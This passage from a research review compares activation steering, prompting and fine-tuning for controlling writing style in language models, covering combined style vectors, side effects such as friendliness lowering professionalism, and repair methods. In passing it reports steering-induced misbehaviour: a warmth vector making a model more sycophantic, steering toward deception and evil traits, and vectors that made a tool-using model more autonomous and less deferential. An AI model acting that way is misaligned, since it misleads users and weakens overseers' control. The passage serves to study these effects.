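| 1 | 2.22 | 0.36 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.08 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0.48 |

ORBIT's advantage is clearest with two tones. With three, it gained less than half a point, and added vectors scored slightly higher in two of the three models. Coherence stayed between 84 and 89, compared with about 91 without steering, so ORBIT avoids the collapse that Subbiah and colleagues saw.

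Ghasemi and colleagues emphasize a score that is positive only when every requested attribute improves, and ORBIT's average was positive in every test. But by their other measures, when three tones were combined, only 39 to 48% of the requested tones improved, depending on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the tone that did worst in each combination fell by 0.99 points on average, the same drop as with added vectors.

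The unsteered answers' average rating rose from 3.9 when the judge was asked about one tone to 5.0 for two and 5.2 for three. It should have stayed about the same, because every tone appears in equally many combinations. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, apparently gives higher ratings when it rates several tones together, so comparing gains within a row is safer than comparing scores across rows.

ORBIT did much better on combinations of deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, gaining 1.4 to 2.0 points with three traits at once. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the methods in the same order for combinations of two and three of these traits in Qwen. But unsteered answers scored below 2 out of 10 on these traits, which left more room to improve, and several of the traits concern an answer's content more than its style.

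### Whether these tests are hard enough

None of the three methods has been tested under the conditions where Subbiah and colleagues found the largest losses. ToneBank uses short questions and a few broad tones, and the style directions come from questions of the same kind. It has no long source documents, rhyme, screenplay form, or change of task. Most of the attributes that Jiang and colleagues tested are not styles. A method could do well on all of these tests and still fail on one of PLUME's combinations, such as a sarcastic email in the third person with hyperbole and an informal tone.

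The methods also tend to do best in the papers that introduced them. K-Steering produced almost no gain in the ORBIT experiments, although its classifier there had half as many units per hidden layer as the original and trained for 5 rounds instead of 30. Jiang and colleagues reported that their method improved Llama-3-8B's scores for helpfulness, coherence and brevity, but when Ghasemi and colleagues ran the released version, all three scores were slightly worse than without steering.

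ORBIT, too, was outscored in a later comparison. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combined nine languages with fourteen behaviours, including formal, informal, funny and serious writing, in nine models. Its score is a harmonic mean, so an answer scores well only if it is in the right language, shows the behaviour and stays relevant. Simply adding the vectors averaged 49.6 out of 100, compared with 48.2 for ORBIT and 43.2 for K-Steering.

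Gurgurov and colleagues' own method scored 82.5. It keeps the difference-of-means directions but trains a small formula, called a gate, to set each direction's strength from the current activation at every layer. When they trained each gate alone and then used two together, the average was only 64.8. They explain that a gate trained alone is never trained on activations that another direction has already changed. Training the gates together let each adjust to the other, and the method also worked with three attributes at once.

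This is the best evidence so far that better control of strength can reduce interference. But the method requires training for each combination, which would be a lot of work for a service whose users choose freely among 36 styles. Languages are also unusually easy to combine with a tone, because almost any tone can be expressed in any language. Two styles that call for conflicting word choices, such as concise and emotional, would be a harder test.

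## Unintended changes in other styles, and the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A clinic may want its chatbot to be both friendly and professional, but telling a model to be friendly often makes its answers less professional. Cho and colleagues measured such side effects for 13 styles, then tried to correct the worst ones by prompting, steering and fine-tuning. They changed only the system prompt when measuring the side effects, so their results aren't direct evidence of what a friendliness vector would do.

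### Side effects of style prompts

The style words come from chatbot instructions in 125 research papers. The researchers kept every word that appeared in at least five papers, except for three about length. Of the 13 words they kept, six concern usefulness (efficient, expert, helpful, impartial, informative, professional) and seven concern social manner (caring, curious, empathetic, engaging, friendly, outgoing, polite).

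Eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-mini, answered 100 opening messages from task-oriented chats and 100 from everyday conversations. They wrote five responses to each message in each of 13 styles. The same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, compared every styled response with a neutral one on all 13 styles, including the 12 that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The win rates for each model and kind of conversation form a 13 × 13 table, called an effect matrix, with a row for each requested style and a column for each judged style. The diagonal holds the intended effects, and the other 156 cells hold the effects on styles that the prompt didn't request.

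Friendliness significantly reduced professionalism in six of the eight models. In everyday conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's friendly responses won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons with its neutral ones on professionalism. This result would be unlikely to arise by chance even if the judge always gave the same verdict on all five responses to a message. On a second set of messages, Qwen3.5-27B's friendly responses were more professional than its neutral ones only 9% of the time.

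Across all matrices, the win rates for unrequested styles were on average 16.6 percentage points from 50%. Noise alone would produce an average of about 2 points, or about 4 if the five verdicts on each message always agreed. In 55.8% of cells, the win rate differed from 50% by at least 10 points, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That share ranged from 26% to 73% between matrices, so steering changes unrequested styles much more often in some models than in others.

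Many of these shifts are harmless or even welcome. Asking for expertise also tends to make a response more informative, and asking for politeness tends to make it more empathetic. Cho and colleagues reserve the term "side effect" for significant shifts that run against the similarity of the two words, which they measure with an embedding model. They put the shift and the similarity on comparable scales and rank the pairs by this score:

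score = |shift − similarity| × smaller of |shift| and |similarity|

The score is zero unless the shift and the similarity have opposite signs. For friendly and professional in Llama, the shift is −0.789 and the similarity is 1.467, so the score is 2.256 × 0.789 = 1.78. The two words are more similar than most pairs in the embedding model, yet asking for one style reduced the other. The average of 16.6 points includes shifts of every kind, so it measures how strongly styles are linked, not how much damage a style prompt does.

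On average, the similarity of the words explained only 12.9% of the variation in win rates. A developer therefore can't work out an instruction's side effects from the meaning of its words, and has to measure them.

The effects also depend on which of two styles the developer requests, which a single correlation between the styles would hide. In everyday conversations, asking for helpful responses made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing responses made them less helpful. In task-oriented chats, asking for expert responses made them seem more curious, but asking for curious responses made them seem less expert. This may be because experts explore alternatives, which looks like curiosity, whereas a model told to be curious asks questions instead of answering the user's.

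### Four ways to repair a side effect

For each model and kind of conversation, the researchers took the highest-scoring pair of styles that suited the setting and tried to undo the side effect. Ten of the 16 pairs were a clash between friendly and professional, in one direction or the other. They tried four repairs:

1. **Prompting.** Ask for both styles, as in "Please be friendly but professional". If the first style had raised the second too much, ask for "impartial but not professional".
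2. **Steering.** Keep the prompt for the first style and add a difference-of-means vector for the second, or subtract it if there is too much of the second.
3. **DPO.** Train the model to prefer the responses from the first repair to those written with the original style prompt.
4. **Fine-tuning on examples.** Train the model to reproduce the responses from the first repair, without showing it the rejected ones.

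The table gives the results on new messages. "Repair" is the average change in the second style's win rate, in the desired direction, and "cost" is the average fall in the requested style's win rate. The last two columns give the number of settings in which the second style ended up on the desired side of 50% and the number in which the requested style fell below 50%.

| Method | Repair (points) | Cost (points) | Second style repaired | Requested style lost |
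|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, all 16 settings | 28.5 | 13.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Prompting, the 12 settings with open models | 32.2 | 17.4 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Steering, 12 settings | 19.2 | 21.9 | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| DPO, 12 settings | 29.8 | 26.9 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples, 12 settings | 26.6 | 22.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In the paper's comparison, DPO has the largest average repair, but the paper averages prompting over 16 settings and the other methods over 12, because two of the models are available only through an online service. On the 12 settings shared by all the methods, prompting repaired more than DPO and cost less. DPO's effect also varied widely between models. It raised the professionalism of friendly responses from 15% to 89% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 16% to 17% for Gemma-4-31B.

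Steering repaired the least, and it caused losses larger than what it repaired. However, the test used a weak version of steering. The vectors came from bare templates that named a topic and a required style, without the user's message. The researchers chose the best of seven layers for each vector but didn't tune its strength, so a vector that was too long or too short stayed that way. According to a note on one published example, the steered response also came from a model that had no instruction to be friendly and no length limit, although the described procedure includes both. If the same was true of the whole test, part of the loss of friendliness attributed to steering came from the missing instruction.

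### Whether side effects are errors

Cho and colleagues attribute the trade-off to models expressing a style through a combination of words and content that also signals other styles. In the friendly responses they examined, Gemma-4-E4B added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", wished users well and asked follow-up questions. In 62% of the comparisons, the friendly response had exclamation marks and the neutral one had none. This difference appeared in 67% of the cases where the judge found the friendly response less professional, but in only 29% of the others.

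The extra detail described earlier probably made expert responses less efficient, since it can obscure the answer. The judge found them less efficient in 52% to 56% of comparisons when the task was to edit a text or answer from a passage, and in 62% to 80% on other topics, where the model had more room to add detail.

These are associations, and the same model both judged the responses and extracted the differences between them. Removing the exclamation marks from friendly responses and judging them again would directly test whether the marks affect the judgments.

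If an exclamation mark is what makes a sentence friendly, removing it to restore professionalism also makes the sentence less friendly. The prompting results suggest that this trade-off applies only to very strong friendliness. In all six models where friendliness had reduced professionalism most, the combined instruction produced responses that beat the neutral ones on both styles. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the win rate rose from 70% to 83% for friendliness and from 36% to 81% for professionalism. So some friendly writing is also professional, but the models don't produce it when the prompt mentions only friendliness.

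In one exchange, a student complains that the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. When prompted to be friendly, Qwen3.5-9B begins "I totally agree!" and talks about how stressed everyone is. When prompted to be friendly and professional, it expresses understanding and suggests asking politely for an extension, which is less warm but arguably a better answer. After DPO to correct the tone, it makes an error by declaring that the deadline is firm, which the student never said.

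Whether the original loss of professionalism counts as an error depends on who is using the chatbot. The exclamation marks may suit a language-practice app, for example. The study includes no survey of which shifts users mind, and no human readers checked the judge's verdicts.

### What style vectors do to other attributes

Braun and colleagues ran the clearest direct test of vectors. They steered summaries for topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity, and measured the other properties each time with trained classifiers and word lists instead of a prompted judge. At moderate strengths, the vectors mostly had little effect on the other properties. The exception was that steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, though steering towards negative sentiment didn't make them toxic. The prompt experiments showed the same kind of asymmetry, which makes sense because an insult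 is nearly always negative but bad news needn't be insulting. Prompts for the same four properties had the same single side effect.

This is encouraging for steering, but readability and sentiment are much less alike than friendliness and professionalism. The examples used to make the vectors were also cleaner than most, because a model wrote them in pairs meant to differ only in the target property.

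Steering towards one attribute also changes closely related ones. In the human ratings collected by Diallo and colleagues, steering towards disgust also raised anger, and the warmth vector of Kirk and colleagues made a model much more sycophantic. *PERSONA* (2026) steers personality traits and finds that a vector for nervousness raises carelessness 18% as much as it raises nervousness. The vectors for the two traits had a correlation of 0.60, so predicting the side effect from their overlap would have greatly overestimated it in this case.

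*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general measure called leakage, the average absolute change in the other traits per unit of change in the target trait. Suppose steering raises extraversion by 2 points and changes four other traits by 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The average absolute change is 0.2, so the leakage is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. A low average can hide one large change, so the separate values are worth reporting too.

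Vectors built for different behaviours can mostly have the same effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five behaviours of a model that uses tools, including autonomy, tool use and deference. Every vector mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, and each affected some other behaviour at least as much as its target. Their effects still differed in detail, with the tool-use vector making the model search the web compulsively and the autonomy vector leading it to run code. Vectors for writing styles could easily overlap in the same way, for example if those labelled "friendly", "caring" and "polite" all mainly made the text warmer.

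Side effects also depend on how researchers compute the vector. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two vectors targeted the same kind of invented fact in Llama-3.1-8B. The one computed with principal component analysis reduced another kind of invented fact, while the one computed with contrastive activation addition increased it. Side effects measured for one vector therefore can't be assumed to hold for another vector that targets the same style. In the same benchmark, steering only when the input called for it often reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect.

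Some attributes need no judge at all. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures the side effects of prompts with formulas for text length, variety of vocabulary and reading difficulty. For difficulty, it uses the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about grade 10. Halving the sentence length and using shorter words, averaging 1.3 syllables, lowers the score to about grade 4. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B judge which of two texts was longer, its answers matched the word count only 84% of the time, and its judgments of vocabulary variety matched the formula only 67% of the time. A formula is therefore the better choice where one exists.

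Length is especially useful to check because Cho and colleagues held it fixed, so changes in it can't appear in their matrix. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one of three methods for steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens at high strengths. With the other two, answers were no longer than those of a model with a suitable system prompt, and steering towards honesty left length stable. Steering towards compassion can therefore make answers wordy, but whether it does depends on the method. For emotions, Diallo and colleagues tracked lexical density, usually defined as the share of words that carry content, and found that it followed readers' ratings of comprehensibility more closely than word length did.

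None of these experiments produced a full effect matrix for style vectors. Repeating the 13 × 13 measurements with 13 vectors, each tuned to change its intended style as much as the corresponding prompt does, would show whether vectors change other styles less than prompts do.

Fine-tuning also changes traits it wasn't aimed at. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained models towards one trait and compared the changes in others with predictions based on how traits correlate in people. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about 0.33. Neither the meaning of a style word nor human psychology is a good guide to what else will change.

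### Control over strength

A steering strength is easier to adjust than the wording of a prompt, as advocates of steering often point out, and Kirk and colleagues found that readers noticed intermediate strengths of their warmth vector. But an ordinary vector is built from examples that either show a style or don't, so doubling its strength doesn't necessarily double the style. Expression often peaks and then falls as the strength increases, as it did for most of the 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak tested.

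*DIAL* (2026) trains for intermediate strengths directly. Its starting point is a way of mixing a model's predictions with and without an instruction:

mixed probability ∝ (probability without instruction)^(1 − α) × (probability with instruction)^α

Suppose an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 0.01 to 0.04. At α = 1, the mixture follows the prompt. Before rescaling, α = 0.5 weakens the instruction's effect, giving √(0.01 × 0.04) = 0.02, and α = 2 strengthens it, giving 0.04² / 0.01 = 0.16. Computing this during generation would require running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* instead trains a small adapter to imitate the mixture by editing activations in a single run.

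Style scores rose steadily with the chosen level in several model families. This is a measured advantage in controlling style strength, but it was obtained with a trained adapter that computes a new edit at each token and has 20.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-9B. The advantage should not be attributed to a plain difference of means.

### Context, speed and long conversations

A steering vector takes up no room in the prompt. This saves little for the styles in this section, since "Please be friendly in your response" is only six words, but it saves more when the alternative is to include pages of someone's past writing. A steered model doesn't generate text faster than an unsteered one, and with *DIAL* it was slightly slower, at 96% to 99% of the original speed.

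Persistence is a stronger argument, because prompted styles fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed reason is that the instruction receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. In principle, a vector added at every token doesn't have this problem.

In Xu and Sheng's long conversations, the model with edited weights kept its style after the prompted model had lost it. But the prompted model lost its style because the program had discarded the system prompt, which a developer can prevent. A developer can also repeat a short instruction at every turn, which adds few tokens, and a fair test of steering would compare it with this option.

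### Access and upkeep

Anyone who can use a chatbot can write a prompt. Steering requires access to the activations, and fine-tuning requires the weights or a company that offers training as a service. Cho and colleagues could therefore test prompting on all eight models but the other three repairs on only six.

Fine-tuning also takes the most preparation. In their experiments, each training run took one to three hours on eight graphics processors, or on a single more powerful one, and produced a model for one pair of styles in one kind of conversation. A vector needs far less computing and storage, and a developer can switch it off instantly. But it has to be recomputed for a new model, whereas a prompt usually carries over and sometimes works better than before, which is why the project on steering Gemini ended.

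### Quality

Prompting beats steering in most comparisons of quality. Bas and Novak's prompted answers scored about 88 out of 100 for coherence and about 80 for relevance, while their steered answers averaged 49.3 and 44.0. Prompting also scored much higher for impersonating public figures (89.1 against 51.4) and for characters such as pirates (88.7 against 67.1), but steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9). The gap in quality is probably exaggerated, because they steered at a single layer and the averages seem to include steering strengths far too high. They announced a comparison with fine-tuning but gave no results.

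The difference is much smaller with gentler steering. In Braun and colleagues' tests on summaries, prompting had almost no effect on quality. For summaries steered towards simple language at a strength of 1, GPT-5-mini rated faithfulness at 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.93 without steering. At a strength of 2, faithfulness fell to 0.69 and fluency to 0.45.

Whether steering gives more control than prompting depends on the size of the model. In the smallest Llama model, a prompt for positive summaries raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, slightly more than steering did at a strength of 1 but much less than at 2, where quality had already declined. In larger models, which follow instructions better, the two methods were about equally effective. Combining them worked best at moderate steering strengths, but at high strengths it did even more damage than steering alone.

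*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also finds that prompting works better than steering overall, and better still when the prompt includes examples. Prompting scored about 3.0 overall, however specific the request was. RePS, the strongest steering method tested, averaged between 2.25 and 2.43 for personality, sentiment and language features. Steering could match or beat prompting only for the most general requests, which counts against the idea that vectors are the tool for fine distinctions.

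The best steering methods that use training can outperform prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version did so on persona traits in all three models they tested. But versions limited to a single direction, as most style vectors are, couldn't reproduce the effect of some kinds of instruction, such as format rules that a program can check.

### Styles that are hard to put into words

Steering seems most useful when a prompt would be difficult to write, for example because the user wants a particular degree of a style. A user who asks a model to "keep it short" may get an answer that is too short, ask for a little more, and then get too much. A slider avoids this guessing, and *DIAL* shows that a well-trained one can work. Its adapter still needs a written instruction, so it doesn't help when the style itself is hard to describe.

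The other difficulty is that people often can't describe their own writing. Someone may recognize a headline as theirs without being able to explain why. StyleVector and *FleetPilot* don't need a description because they compute directions from the person's past texts. The alternative is a prompt containing the same texts, which doesn't need a description either. In the tests of personal style, such prompts often provided most of the improvement in word overlap, and vectors added a little more.

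That small addition may matter to the writer, or it may be too slight to notice. To find out, researchers could give people two drafts in their own style, one from a model prompted with their past texts and one from the same model with the same prompt plus steering, and ask which they would rather send. They should include people who say they can't describe how they write, since the argument for steering is strongest for them.
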